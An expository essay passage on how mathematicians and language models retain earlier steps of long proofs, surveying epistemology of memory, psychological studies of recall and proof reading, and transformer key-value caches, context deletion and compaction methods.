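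His main case is a badly formed belief. A father comes to believe, falsely, that Hannibal fought in the Third Punic War because his six-year-old son told him so, although he had good reason to doubt the boy. Years later, the father has forgotten where he got the belief. He knows that there were three Punic Wars and that Rome fought Carthage in them, but he has found no evidence for or against his belief about Hannibal. According to preservationism, it is irrational for him to hold the belief because it was irrational for him to form it.

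McGrath disagrees. If the father is irrational to keep the belief, he ought to abandon it. But as far as he can now tell, it is no worse than his belief that there were three Punic Wars, which he plainly should not abandon. If he gave up one and kept the other, he could not explain why. People often defend a belief by saying they had no reason to give it up, but they do not defend giving one up by saying they had no reason to keep it.

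A critic may say that the father is blameless but not rational. Someone who has never heard that the gambler's fallacy is a fallacy may bet on red after a run of blacks, and we might excuse him without calling him rational. McGrath replies that keeping the belief about Hannibal is appropriate, given everything the father has to go on. And even if the father is only blameless, preservationism does not explain why he is.

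The father's forgotten evidence no longer sustains his belief, though another critic may say that the belief still rests on the boy's word. McGrath gives the similar case of a person who learned about Florence Nightingale's reforms from a family friend and has since forgotten the source. If she now discovers that the friend is unreliable, she has no reason to give up her belief about Nightingale, because nothing suggests to her that it came from him.

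Burge and others object that conservatism lets an irrational belief become rational merely because someone holds it. To meet this objection, McGrath widens the range of defeaters. A gambler who still remembers his fallacious reasoning has everything he needs to see that it is bad, and this defeats his right to the belief even if he never notices the fallacy. The father no longer has the materials for such a defeater. McGrath counts only defeaters that a person could construct by a simple exercise of ordinary human abilities. For example, the logician Gottlob Frege accepted an axiom from which Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction. Frege's other beliefs already contained what Russell used, but deriving the contradiction from them took brilliance, so on McGrath's account Frege was rational to accept the axiom until Russell wrote to him.

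This has an odd result when applied to proofs. Suppose a prover makes an elementary slip at line 300. While she remembers the line, she has the materials for a defeater and is irrational to believe her theorem, but she becomes rational once she forgets the line. A referee put a similar case to McGrath, in which a woman remembers seeing her brother-in-law several times with a stranger, concludes that he is cheating on her sister, and takes a pill that erases those memories. McGrath admits that it is counterintuitive for forgetting to improve her position, but replies that she loses other things of value, such as knowledge or at least reliability.

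This reply leaves much of preservationism intact. McGrath does not dispute Burge's claim that whether a person knows something depends on the whole history of her warrant, including the parts she can no longer recall. Burge already allows that someone can be entitled to believe what she is told even if the speaker had no warrant for it, and McGrath asks why he does not treat memory the same way. If Burge did, he could agree that the father is rational to keep his belief and still hold that the father cannot know by memory what he never had good reason to believe. The same would apply to a prover who has forgotten her slip.

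Conservatism also rarely applies in the middle of a proof. In the final form of the view, merely holding a belief gives a person some justification for it only if she has no defeaters, no materials for constructing them and no special information about her past evidence. A prover who still remembers how she established the lemma has such information, so her believing it adds no justification. The view applies mainly to long-held beliefs whose origins people have forgotten.

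### When a defeater disappears

Jennifer Lackey's *Memory as a generative epistemic source* (2005) attacks the assumption that people can know or justifiedly believe by memory only what they already knew or justifiedly believed. One way to challenge it is to describe someone who loses a defeater. Suppose a prover correctly follows lines 1 to 4 on Monday. A colleague she has every reason to trust then tells her that line 4 contains a mistake. He is wrong, but she has no answer to him. She stubbornly keeps believing the lemma, without justification. By Friday she has forgotten the whole conversation. She has not looked at the proof again, yet she now seems to be justified, which the assumption rules out.

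The preservationist answers that the proof supplied the justification on Monday, the colleague's remark blocked it, and it took effect again once the prover forgot the remark. *Preserving Preservationism*, Thomas Senor's reply to Lackey, explains what it would take for a source to generate justification. When Senor sees a water bottle on his desk in good light, perception gives him both the belief and its justification. Memory has given the prover neither, and has only lost the remark that blocked the justification. McGrath mentions a similar suggestion by Robert Audi, that a source of justification must be something present from which the justification derives, rather than the absence of something that would destroy it.

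This seems right, but the preservationist now has to say that memory preserves prima facie justification, and that overall justification also depends on which defeaters a person has at the time. She can no longer hold that a belief that was unjustified all things considered on Monday must still be unjustified on Friday.

*Memory as an epistemically generative source* (The Brains Blog, 2019) mentions another of Lackey's cases, in which a person perceives a fact while her attention is elsewhere. If she forms a belief about it only when she later recalls the scene, memory had no earlier belief to preserve. The post accepts that memory can generate justification but rejects Lackey's defense of that view. A preservationist can say that perception had already given the person a reason for the belief, though she didn't use that reason until later.

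More recently, Tooming and Miyazono's *Prospects for epistemic generationism about memory* argues that memory must meet rather demanding conditions to generate justification in a substantive sense, and that it sometimes meets them. The paper draws on research into event completion, in which people remember seeing part of an event they never saw. If people fill such gaps reliably, memory may justify them in believing more than they perceived. A prover might also remember a step she never took. Even if she is usually right about such steps, her record makes the step only probable, and a demonstration requires her to see that it follows.

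### Huemer's two conditions

Michael Huemer proposed a view in 1999 that combines parts of these accounts. As McGrath reports it, a remembered belief is justified if and only if the person formed it properly and has maintained it properly since. A prover can fail the second condition after a good proof, for example by ignoring a serious objection to it. The father fails the first condition, so McGrath thinks Huemer's view has the same implausible consequence as preservationism, unless Huemer means to distinguish justification from rationality.

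Huemer accepts that justified beliefs stay justified, but holds that memory can sometimes generate justification. According to Frise, Huemer argues from an example like that of Smith's twin, except that the person has already existed for five minutes. She has no earlier life in which another source could have justified what she seems to remember. Huemer can say that she first forms these beliefs when she first thinks of them. If seeming to remember something is a proper way to form a belief, she meets both conditions.

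### Three people who cannot give a proof

The accounts differ most clearly on people who remember a result but cannot prove it. Ruth proved Euclid's lemma correctly at school and has forgotten the proof. Paul added 1 to the first prime, to the product of the first two primes, and so on up to the product of the first five. The results, 3, 7, 31, 211 and 2,311, are all prime, and he took this as proof that such numbers always are. The next one, 30,031, is not prime, but Paul stopped before reaching it, and he has forgotten how he reached his conclusion. Nina seems to remember proving the lemma, but she missed that class and had no opinion about the lemma until today. None of them has any reason for doubt, and each now seems to remember the result.

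| Account | Ruth: sound proof, forgotten | Paul: faulty proof, forgotten | Nina: false memory of a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burge's preservationism | Justified, and a priori | Not justified | Not justified, as there is nothing to preserve |
| Reconstructive objection | Justified if the beliefs that sustain her memory are; empirical if they are | Left open | Left open |
| Evidentialism | Justified | Justified | Justified |
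| McGrath's conservatism | Rational to keep the belief | Rational to keep the belief | Rational to keep the belief once she has it |
| Lackey's generative account | Justified | Left open, as no defeater has disappeared | Left open |
| Huemer's two conditions | Justified if she has maintained the belief properly | Not justified | Justified if seeming to remember is a proper way to form a belief |

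The accounts disagree about Paul because one can assess either Paul or his argument. He would be unreasonable to drop a belief that seems to him as secure as the rest of his mathematics. But if he uses that belief as a step in a proof, the proof fails, however reasonable he is, because he never established that step. Whether a long demonstration supports its conclusion is a question about the argument, and on that question the preservationist is right about Paul.

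Nina's case is harder for a preservationist. She reasons from her apparent memory just as Ruth does, and the lemma is true, but the preservationist has to say that only Ruth has warrant for it. To find out which of them to rely on, someone would have to ask for the proof, as Leibniz's auditor asks for the books, and Ruth would have to work it out again.

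## How people remember proofs

Ruth proved Euclid's lemma at school and can still state it, though she has forgotten the proof. Whether she states it correctly depends on what people retain. Psychologists have mostly tested memory with stories and lists of words. A few researchers have studied people reading proofs, but the readers had the proofs in front of them.

### A story retold from memory

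In the 1910s the Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett asked people to read a Native American folk tale, "The War of the Ghosts", twice at their normal speed. They wrote it out from memory about 15 minutes later and again at longer and longer intervals, in one case after ten years. In the tale, a young man joins a war party, hears that he is wounded, feels nothing, and concludes that his companions are ghosts. The next morning something black comes out of his mouth and he dies.

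Bartlett's readers changed canoes to boats and seal hunting to fishing, and they soon left out the place names. One decided that "Ghosts" must be the name of a clan, which made the story easier to follow. Most of the large changes appeared in the first version a person wrote, and that person's later versions kept its form. Bartlett concluded that remembering is "an imaginative reconstruction" and hardly ever exact.

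For decades nobody managed to replicate this result, until Bergman and Roediger (1999) did so with the same story in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?* They tested people after 15 minutes, a week and six months. The longer the delay, the more of what people wrote was distorted, and at long delays they also added new material. In *Disparate Effects of Repeated Testing*, Wheeler and Roediger found that the interval between tests was the main reason Bartlett's readers got worse with repeated tests when people in other experiments had improved. Bartlett noted in *Experiments on Remembering*, a chapter of his 1932 book, that frequent retelling quickly fixes the form of a story, while long gaps let it go on changing.

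Ost and Costall argue in *Misremembering Bartlett* that Bartlett overstated his conclusion and that textbooks have repeated the overstatement. One woman in his experiments still remembered two of the tale's proper names ten years later. His own theory also allows for accurate memory. He thought people fit new material into a schema, an organised body of past experience, altering what fits badly and keeping what fits well more or less as it was.

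Most facts about divisibility fit what a mathematician already expects. On Bartlett's theory, people are most likely to misremember facts that go against their expectations. Someone who once learned that *N* + 1 in Euclid's proof need not be prime may later remember the simpler, false claim that it always is.

### Words that were never on the list

In *Creating False Memories*, Roediger and McDermott (1995) gave people lists of 12 words, all associated with a word that was not on the list. One list included "bed", "rest" and "awake", but not "sleep". Immediately afterwards, people wrote down the words they remembered, and they wrongly included the missing word 40 percent of the time.

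People also make this mistake when they only have to recognise words. *Short-Term Phantom Recollection in 8–10-Year-Olds and Young Adults* cites an experiment in which people accepted the missing word 81 percent of the time, nearly as often as words they had studied. In 58 percent of cases, they said they remembered the word being presented, about as often as they did for words on the list. Nina seems to remember proving the lemma in a class she missed. If a false memory of a proof can be this vivid, she cannot tell from the experience alone that she is wrong.

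Researchers designed these lists to mislead people. *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, by Stadler, Roediger and McDermott, compared 36 of them and found that some misled at least 60 percent of the people tested, and others far fewer. The review *Escape from Illusion* reports that people can make fewer of these errors when they study the words or try to remember them under better conditions.

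Fuzzy-trace theory explains these errors by supposing that people store two memory traces in parallel. A verbatim trace records surface details, such as the exact words, and a gist trace records the meaning. *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects* gives the example of a bank robbery, where the colour of the robber's jacket is a verbatim detail and the robbery itself is the gist. Verbatim traces fade faster, so people come to rely more on gist. People think they saw "sleep" because it fits the gist of the list.

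The gist of Euclid's lemma is that numbers have prime divisors. It is easy to forget that the lemma covers only numbers greater than 1, because "every whole number has a prime divisor" has the same gist. Such a detail rarely matters in a story, but in mathematics omitting it can make a true statement false. A language model that still has the lemma in its context at least has the exact wording.

A verbatim trace can also prevent a mistake. *Context and target recollection for words and pictures in young adults* describes recollection rejection, in which a person rejects something similar to what she saw because she remembers the original. A prover who remembers the phrase "greater than 1" can likewise reject a version of the lemma without it, even if she has forgotten why the phrase is there.

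### How much a prover can hold at once

Working memory is the small amount of information a person can keep in mind for immediate use. Miller's figure of seven items, which Champagne used in discussing Descartes, is now widely considered too high for unfamiliar material. The psychologist Nelson Cowan proposed a limit of about four chunks, where a chunk is a group of items a person treats as a unit. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the example of 911 007 101 123, which has twelve digits but only four chunks for someone who recognises the groups.

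Later work has qualified this figure without raising it much. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes an experiment by Chen and Cowan in which people who could not silently rehearse recalled about three chunks, whether the chunks were single words or well-learned pairs. Capacity also varies with the material. People can recall around eight digits and nearly six concrete words, but only one or two shaded cubes. *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory* reports that Cowan and colleagues fitted their data best with a model in which some chunks fall apart and others stay in long-term memory, where they take up no working memory.

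None of these experiments measured how many inferences a person can hold in mind. But Descartes' exercise with the magnitudes A to E requires holding four relations at once, which is about the limit Cowan proposed.

Chunks can contain other chunks. *The Emergence of Miller's Magic Number on a Sparse Distributed Memory* (Linhares, Chada and Aranha, 2011) gives the example of paragraphs made of phrases, phrases made of words, and words made of letters. If a prover divides a long proof into four parts, then keeps dividing each part into four, after five rounds she has 1,024 pieces, enough for a thousand-step proof, and she never has to think about more than four at once. She still relies on long-term memory for the parts she is not working on, as she does when she divides a proof into lemmas.

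### Poincaré on the order of a proof

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré wondered why his memory did not fail him in long proofs. In his essay *L'Invention Mathématique*, he admits that he cannot add without making mistakes and would be a poor chess player. He would reject a move as dangerous, consider several others, and then play the first one because he had forgotten the danger. Yet he can follow difficult mathematics in which most chess players would get lost.

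He explains this by saying that the "general march of the reasoning" guides his memory. A proof is a series of syllogisms, or small inferences, in a certain order, and the order matters much more than the individual inferences. If he has a feeling for the order, he need not fear forgetting an inference, because each one falls into place without effort. He adds that when he repeats a proof he has learned, he reinvents it to some extent.

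Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes shows how this could work. The plan is to take a list of primes, multiply them to get *N*, add 1, find a prime that divides *N* + 1, and show that this prime is not on the list. A prover who remembers only this plan knows that she needs a lemma to show that *N* + 1 has a prime divisor, and so knows roughly what the lemma must say.

The readers of "The War of the Ghosts" also had a general impression to guide them, but it gave them little reason to remember canoes rather than boats. The plan of a proof rules out many mistakes because a wrong step usually fails to lead to the next one. But some wrong steps do lead to the next one. For example, the false lemma that every whole number has a prime divisor leads to line 6 just as well as the true one. So remembering the order of the steps protects a prover better against leaving one out than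 against remembering one slightly wrong.

Poincaré was describing his own experience, and mathematicians are not always right about how they work. Some have told interviewers that they first skim a proof for its structure before reading the details. Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, tested this by recording the eye movements of 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates while they judged whether six short proofs were valid. If the mathematicians had skimmed, they would have reached the last line early, but on average they first looked at it halfway through their reading time. One mathematician said afterwards that she usually scans a proof first, but her eye movements showed no initial scan.

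Later studies make it less likely that the proofs were too short to need skimming, or that the mathematicians were describing how they read to understand a proof rather than to check it. *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics* (Inglis and Alcock, 2018) found no skimming when mathematicians read research papers and the proofs in them. *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension* (Panse, Alcock and Inglis, 2018) found that people's eye movements hardly differed between reading to check and reading to understand. Mathematicians who report skimming are probably mistaken about their own habits. Poincaré's claim was about remembering a proof, so this does not refute it, but it is a reason not to accept his account on his word alone.

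### What mathematicians do with a proof in front of them

In the first eye-movement study, the mathematicians looked from one line to another 78.8 times per proof on average, and the undergraduates 53.3 times. Most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines. Alcock (Oxford University Press, 2016) contrasts this with ordinary reading, which is fairly linear, and says that mathematicians look back and forth most when a proof doesn't state its justifications.

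One of the six proofs resembled Euclid's but relied on the false claim that every number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime divisor that also leaves remainder 1. The number 9 is a counterexample, because its only prime divisor is 3. All the mathematicians rejected the proof, but only 55 percent of the undergraduates did. Inglis and Alcock counted how often readers looked from a line to the previous one and back, which they took as a sign of searching for the reason that connects the two. Mathematicians did this 14.9 more times where a line needed such a reason than where it did not, compared with 5.0 more times for undergraduates.

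An eye tracker records where people look but not why, so searching is a plausible interpretation of the eye movements. It suggests that experts work out connections the author left implicit, even when they can see every line.

Experts do not always agree on whether a proof is valid, even when they have the whole text. Five of the 12 mathematicians rejected a proof that earlier researchers had treated as correct, and the group split six to six on another. Some complained about the presentation, while others objected to unstated assumptions.

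In the study, mathematicians looked back as they read, mostly at the line just above. The proofs stayed on the screen until each person reached a verdict, so the study does not show how well mathematicians remember a lemma from many pages earlier.

### Recalling, rebuilding and rereading

Suppose a prover needs a lemma from a thousand lines earlier. She can recall its statement, rebuild its proof, or look back at the page. Each option affects her justification for using it differently.

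If she recalls the statement, she relies on her original warrant for it, which on Burge's view her memory has preserved. The evidence about gist matters most here, because if she has forgotten the restriction to numbers greater than 1, that warrant does not support the statement she now remembers.

Someone who rebuilds the proof gains a new justification for believing the lemma, even if she made a mistake the first time or never proved it at all, so Nina can do this as well as Ruth. Either of them may start from a vague memory and still end up with a proof, because she now sees why each step follows. Rebuilding may also correct her memory. If she tries to prove that every whole number has a prime divisor, she should notice that the argument does not work for 1.

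Psychologists also describe remembering as rebuilding. Bartlett's readers filled gaps with whatever seemed to fit, often without noticing, and nothing in the process tested the result. A prover who rebuilds a lemma, by contrast, has to be able to justify what she fills in. However, Inglis and Alcock mention an earlier study in which mathematicians sometimes filled a gap in a proof by trying examples. Trying a few numbers may convince a prover that the lemma is true, but it only gives her evidence and doesn't prove the lemma again.

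A mathematician who looks back at her written proof uses perception. Her warrant becomes partly empirical if she simply trusts the statement in her notes, but not if she reads lines 1 to 4 of the proof and sees again why they hold, because she is then rebuilding the proof.

In practice a mathematician may do all three within a minute. She recalls that there was a lemma about prime divisors, checks its wording on the page, and works out for herself why it applies to *N* + 1. Her grounds for accepting line 6 then include memory, the written text and new reasoning, and she may not be able to say afterwards how much she relied on each.

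### Whether people store and replay their steps

The experiments are strong evidence against the Hall of Records, the view of memory that Christensen and Kornblith attack. But people do not rebuild every memory from scratch either. In an experiment in *Bartlett revisited*, people who recalled the same word list several times remembered as many words on the last attempt as on the first.

Burge's account requires the prover to retain what the lemma states and the fact that she accepted it, but she can forget its wording and proof. The psychological evidence shows that this kind of memory can fail, but not how often it fails when mathematicians recall their lemmas.

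Error rates from stories and word lists are a poor guide to how often mathematicians misremember proofs. Bartlett chose a tale that his readers would find strange, whereas a mathematician usually knows her subject well. The steps of a proof also follow from one another, unlike the words on a list, so she can often detect a false memory by trying to use it. But many theorems in a field resemble one another as closely as "rest" and "sleep", and a prover who has read a dozen results about divisors could easily think she has proved a similar one when she hasn't.

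Poincaré's account and the work on chunking suggest that a mathematician remembers the plan of a long proof and the statements of its main lemmas, and works out many of the smaller steps again when she needs them. If so, she should be most careful about the exact conditions in those statements, because she can't use the plan to recover them if it works equally well with a false version of the lemma.

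## What a language model keeps from one token to the next

A language model that has written Euclid's lemma keeps the words "greater than 1" in its context unless software removes them. Most systems also keep many intermediate results from processing those words. Understanding what these results add requires looking inside a single forward pass.

### How a model writes one token

Most current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each layer calculates with numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed while the model writes. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, set out the calculation in full. Simplified, it has five steps:

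1. The model converts the latest token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers.
2. In each layer, it calculates three shorter vectors from this one: a query, a key and a value.
3. It compares the query with the key of every token so far and turns the results into shares that add up to 1. It then adds up the tokens' values in proportion to their shares. This operation is called attention.
4. It adds the result to the token's vector, processes the vector further, and passes it to the next layer.
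5. After the last layer, it calculates the probabilities from which the system picks the next token, and the model starts again at step 1 with that token.

In symbols, let *q* be the latest token's query, *k*ⱼ and *v*ⱼ the key and value of token *j*, and *d* the number of entries in a key. Step 3 is then

*s*ⱼ = *q* · *k*ⱼ / √*d*,  *a*ⱼ = exp(*s*ⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(*s*ᵢ),  output = Σⱼ *a*ⱼ*v*ⱼ.

Suppose there are only three tokens, with scores *s* of 3, 1 and 0. Their shares *a* are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the output is mostly the first token's value, with a little of the other two. Each layer has several units called attention heads, which do this in parallel with different weights.

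A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they stay the same as the text grows. The system can therefore store them in the key-value cache instead of recalculating them for every new token. The cache is far larger than the text. Qasim and colleagues put it at 136 kilobytes per token for Gemma 3-4B, a small open model from Google. The token itself can be stored as its number in a fixed list, which fits into three bytes.

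### What the model has at line 6

Suppose the model has just written "so by the lemma some" in line 6, and the next word should be "prime". Lines 1 to 5 are in its context word for word, and the cache holds their keys and values for every layer. If an attention head's query closely matches the keys of "prime divisor" in the lemma, the values of those tokens will strongly affect what comes next.

Those values can hold information that the words don't. The model calculated the values for line 4 while it could attend to lines 1 to 3, so they may include results that it never wrote down. *DARIC* (2026), a paper on reusing cached results, reports that a passage's keys and values differ depending on whether a model processes it alone or after its true preceding text. The lemma's keys and values at line 6 therefore reflect whatever came before the lemma.

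Pan and colleagues describe "iteration heads", attention heads that fetch earlier results by attending to text the model itself has generated. In a counting task, for example, such a head attends to "Step 4" when the model is about to write "Step 5". They also describe neurons in Llama 2 that hold partial results in arithmetic, such as a carried digit. So a transformer can use an earlier line roughly as Euclid uses his lemma, though further tests are needed to tell whether a particular model does so at line 6.

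Burge's prover remembers whether she accepted a step, but a model has no separate record of which lines are established. It can distinguish the lemma from the supposition in line 7, that *q* is on the list, only by the wording, such as the "if" that begins line 7. It also has no separate record of who wrote the lines, so lines 1 to 4 would give the same keys and values if a user had supplied them.

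The model also has its weights at every step. They may be enough to reproduce line 6 of a proof as widely printed as Euclid's, but the model depends on the context and the cache for a lemma that nobody has published.

### Whether the text carries everything

Levy and colleagues argue that only the text carries information from one pass to the next, and that the cache adds none. They illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. To get the next number, you multiply the first number so far by the last, the second by the second-to-last, and so on, then add the products. From 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14, this gives 14 + 5 + 4 + 5 + 14 = 42. A program that receives the first five numbers can find the sixth without any memory of how it found the others. The sequence doesn't show the products, so it contains everything the program needs to continue but doesn't explain how the program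 works. The program could also write every number with 10 added, as 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, if it subtracted 10 before each calculation. A reader would then misunderstand the numbers, but the program would still continue the sequence correctly.

Levy and colleagues' claim holds for any fixed model that still has its whole text and calculates exactly. Qasim and colleagues tested the claim on six models with 135 million to 4 billion weights. They removed the cache, so each model had to recalculate everything for every new token, and they always selected the most probable token. Each model produced the same 30 tokens as it had with the cache.

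In practice, computers round numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In a common 16-bit format, 2048 + 1 rounds back to 2048, so (2048 + 1) + 1 gives 2048, while 2048 + (1 + 1) gives 2050. Using a cache changes the order of some additions. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, ran three models on school mathematics problems with and without a cache, generating up to 128 tokens each time. In every case the two texts differed somewhere, even when the models always took the most probable token. With 32-bit numbers, no tokens differed.

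This result is compatible with Qasim and colleagues' proof, which assumes that both calculations add numbers in the same order. The result means that a real cache can hold rounding errors that the text does not determine. These errors matter when two tokens are almost equally probable. Accuracy was higher with the cache in eight of nine conditions, but Chodavarapu and Xu take this as a sign that the rounding errors are systematic, not that the cache improves reasoning. Nothing in their results suggests that the errors carry information about earlier steps.

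If the calculation is exact, keeping the keys and values of lines 1 to 4 has the same effect on the next token as recalculating them. A mathematician who proves the lemma again may discover a mistake, but a system that recalculates the cache doesn't check the proof. It computes the keys and values from the existing words of lines 1 to 4, so it reproduces them exactly even for a line that contains a mistake.

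Keeping and recalculating can have different results if the text changes. Suppose someone deletes "greater than 1" from the lemma. Recalculating then gives keys and values for the false version, while the old cache still contains those for the true one. If the text stays the same, the stored numbers differ only in their history. Someone who thinks, as Burge does, that warrant depends on a belief's history might ask whether a recalculated state has the right history. But both states come from the same lines, so neither gives the lemma any support that those lines lack.

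### Text that is present but has little effect

A model can have the lemma in its context and still fail to use it. *PENCIL* (Yang, Srebro and colleagues, 2025) reports, citing earlier research, that retrieval can get worse in a long context even when the text is within the model's limit. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* also notes that "response quality degrades as a conversation grows".

To look for a cause, Lei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay*, identified the most important intermediate results in a model's reasoning on 60 problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. They then inserted blank filler between each result and the answer. When the filler increased this distance by 40 percent, the average attention score from the answer to the result fell by 19.2 percent in Qwen3-8B and 3.3 percent in Gemma-4-31B, measured at the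 last suitable layer of each model.

An earlier result loses influence only if its score (*s*ⱼ in the formula for attention) falls more than those of other tokens, because the shares depend only on the differences between scores. If the scores of 3, 1 and 0 all fell by 1, to 2, 0 and −1, the shares would still be 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

Lei and colleagues therefore tested a remedy, InsightReplay. The model stops from time to time, writes out its main results so far, and continues with all the earlier text in its context. They tried this on six open models and four sets of problems in mathematics, science and programming. With three rounds of restating, average accuracy rose by 1.65 percentage points, from about 62 percent. The largest gain was 9.2 points, on a set of 62 programming problems.

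Some of this gain could come from the extra computation that a longer chain of thought allows. As a control, Lei and colleagues told the models to double-check their work without restating anything, which added 0.61 points. They credit the remaining 1.04 points to restating. But three rounds of restating lengthened the output by 36 percent on average, while double-checking lengthened it by only 12 percent. A fairer comparison is with a single round of restating, which lengthened the output by 14 percent and added 0.90 points, 0.29 more than double-checking. So restating earlier results probably helps these models, but most of the benefit may come from the additional computation. The models had at most 35 billion weights, and larger ones may need less help.

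In another experiment, Lei and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B different texts to precede its answer and measured the probability it assigned to the correct one:

| Text before the answer | Average length in tokens | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| The full reasoning | 16,731 | 0.512 |
| The full reasoning, then 5 to 7 key results from it | 16,967 | 0.545 |
| The key results alone | 236 | 0.387 |
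| Random tokens, then the key results | 16,967 | 0.127 |

Adding the key results raised the probability even though the reasoning they came from was already in the context, which suggests that the model had not been making full use of that reasoning. With the key results alone, which were 1.4 percent as long as the full reasoning, the probability was still three quarters as high. The drop of a quarter suggests that a derivation can be useful to a model even when its results are stated elsewhere. The last row shows that results can have little effect even right before the answer, if a great deal of meaningless text precedes them.

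### Deleting the derivation

A long context takes up memory and slows the model down, so developers have looked for ways to delete parts of it. Deleting them can leave a model with a result but no proof, like Locke's geometer.

Yang and colleagues built their system, PENCIL, around such deletions. The model writes one marker where a sub-problem begins, another where its answer begins, and a third where the answer ends. When the third marker appears, software removes the markers and the work:

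context + work + answer → context + answer.

The software then keeps only the words of the answer and recalculates their keys and values, because the text before them has changed. Yang and colleagues trained small models from scratch on logic puzzles that require searching through many possibilities. For logical formulas with ten variables, the longest text the model had to handle fell from 151,661 tokens to 649. Accuracy was 100 percent, compared with 73 percent for a model that kept all the text.

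Deletion works well here because later steps need only the outcome of each search, such as "false". Similarly, line 6 of Euclid's proof uses the lemma's statement but none of the reasoning behind it. But mathematicians sometimes want to reuse the method of an earlier proof, which requires more than its statement.

In *The Markovian Thinker* (2025), by Aghajohari and colleagues, the model reasons in chunks of a fixed size, for example 8,000 tokens. After each chunk, the software clears the context and starts a new prompt with a short carryover, such as the last part of the chunk. Through training, the model learns to put what it will need into the carryover. As *InftyThink+* (2026) explains, the state stays the same size while the reasoning can continue over many chunks. To use a lemma from chunk 1 in chunk 20, the model has to carry it over 19 times. If it drops the phrase "greater than 1"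 from the lemma once, it has no earlier copy to restore it from.

### Summaries with hidden contents

In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) keep a summary of each part of the reasoning, along with the summary's keys and values. They made training examples from 228,000 worked solutions in mathematics, science and programming. A language model scored the places where each solution could be divided, and an algorithm used the scores to divide it into blocks. A language model then summarised each block, and a separate model call judged whether the summary could replace the block.

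Only 28 percent of the first summaries passed. They typically kept the topic but left out details such as exact formulas and intermediate values. After corrections, 92 percent passed. Blocks averaged about 1,150 tokens and their summaries 194, about one sixth as long.

Kontonis and colleagues trained their models on these examples in two stages. In the first, the model learned to write blocks and summaries with the whole text available. In the second, the training software hid each block from all later tokens once its summary was complete, so the summaries had to contain what the model would need. Accuracy dropped only slightly for the largest model, Qwen3-32B. Its score on the 2026 AIME fell from 75.2 to 72.6 percent, and its cache needed about half as much memory at its peak.

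Memento deletes a block only after the model has summarised it. The model therefore calculates the summary's keys and values while the block is still available, and they stay in the cache afterwards. To test whether this matters, Kontonis and colleagues let Qwen3-8B write each summary as usual, then recalculated its keys and values from only the question and the summaries so far, without changing the summary's words. Accuracy on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME fell from 66.1 to 50.8 percent.

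Part of this 15-point fall may have occurred because the second stage of training did not include recalculated summaries. In that stage, the keys and values of every summary were computed with the derivation in context. A model trained with recalculated summaries might lose fewer points.

A separate experiment by Kontonis and colleagues gives evidence that the cache holds information about the deleted text. They put a random five-digit code into one block of reasoning and trained a small network to guess its digits from the keys and values of nearby summaries. The wording of the summaries was unrelated to the code, and guessing at random would get 10 percent of the digits right. In the larger of two models, Qwen3-32B, the network got 71 percent right from the summary of the block that contained the code. It got 23 percent right from the next summary, which the model wrote after the block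 was deleted, so that information can only have come through the keys and values of earlier summaries. The network did no better than chance on a summary that preceded the code.

Levy and colleagues' claim does not hold for Memento if "the text" means the text still in the context. Their formula only adds tokens and never removes them, so in the case they describe, the cache holds no information that the text lacks. The claim could be defended by counting deleted text too, since anyone who had saved it could recalculate the cache from it, but the model no longer has that text.

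If Memento replaced lines 1 to 4 with the lemma's statement, the keys and values of that statement might contain something about why the lemma is true. The experiments show only that some information about a deleted block survives and that accuracy falls when the keys and values are recalculated. What a model does with the surviving information is still unknown.

### Compaction in current products

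Companies now offer similar methods commercially, called compaction. Anthropic's model Claude writes a summary that replaces the older turns of a conversation. AWS's *Compaction*, a guide to using Claude through Amazon's cloud service, lists two beta versions, with names dated January and September 2026. The January version runs automatically once a conversation reaches a set length. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes another option, which removes the model's thinking from earlier turns, so a derivation can disappear while the answer it led to stays in the conversation.

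According to Kontonis and colleagues, compaction of this kind usually starts afresh from the summary. Any information the old cache held about the deleted text is then lost, as in their experiment with recalculated summaries. The summary's wording therefore matters a great deal. If it changed line 7's "if *q* were on the list" to "*q* is on the list", it would present a supposition as a result, and the earlier text that could reveal the error would be gone.

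OpenAI instead returns an encrypted item that carries forward "key prior state and reasoning" but that people are not meant to interpret. Software for testing models from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lets testers use a provider's own compaction or ask for a summary, and they can add instructions about what to preserve. A user who has saved the original proof can compare it with a written summary, but not with an encrypted item.

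### People and models compared

The table compares a mathematician with models that keep different amounts of their text.

| | What is kept | In what form | How it fails | Whether anyone can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematician relying on memory | The plan, the main lemmas and some of the reasons | Traces, from which she partly rebuilds the proof | She loses conditions such as "greater than 1", or remembers a proof she never gave | Only by proving the result again or finding a record |
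| Mathematician with her written proof | Every line, along with what she remembers | Text and memory | She misreads a line or trusts one that was always wrong | Yes, line by line |
| Model with its whole text | Every token | Exact text, with keys and values that the system can recalculate | An earlier line has too little effect on later ones | The text, yes; its effect on later lines, only by experiment |
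| Memento | Summaries | Text, with keys and values that reflect deleted text | The summary leaves something out, or the system loses its keys and values | The summary, against a saved original; the keys and values, only partly and with special tools |
| PENCIL, the Markovian Thinker and summary compaction | An answer, a carryover or a summary | Text | What is kept contains a mistake or leaves something out | Against a saved original, or by proving the result again |
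| OpenAI's compaction | A compressed version of earlier state and reasoning | An encrypted item | A user cannot tell what it has left out | Not by the user |

Levy and colleagues point out that people use notes to supplement memory, whereas a model carries its state only in its tokens. A model with its whole text available is therefore more like a mathematician reading her own proof than one remembering it. It cannot misremember a lemma in that text, but it may copy the lemma wrongly or ignore it.

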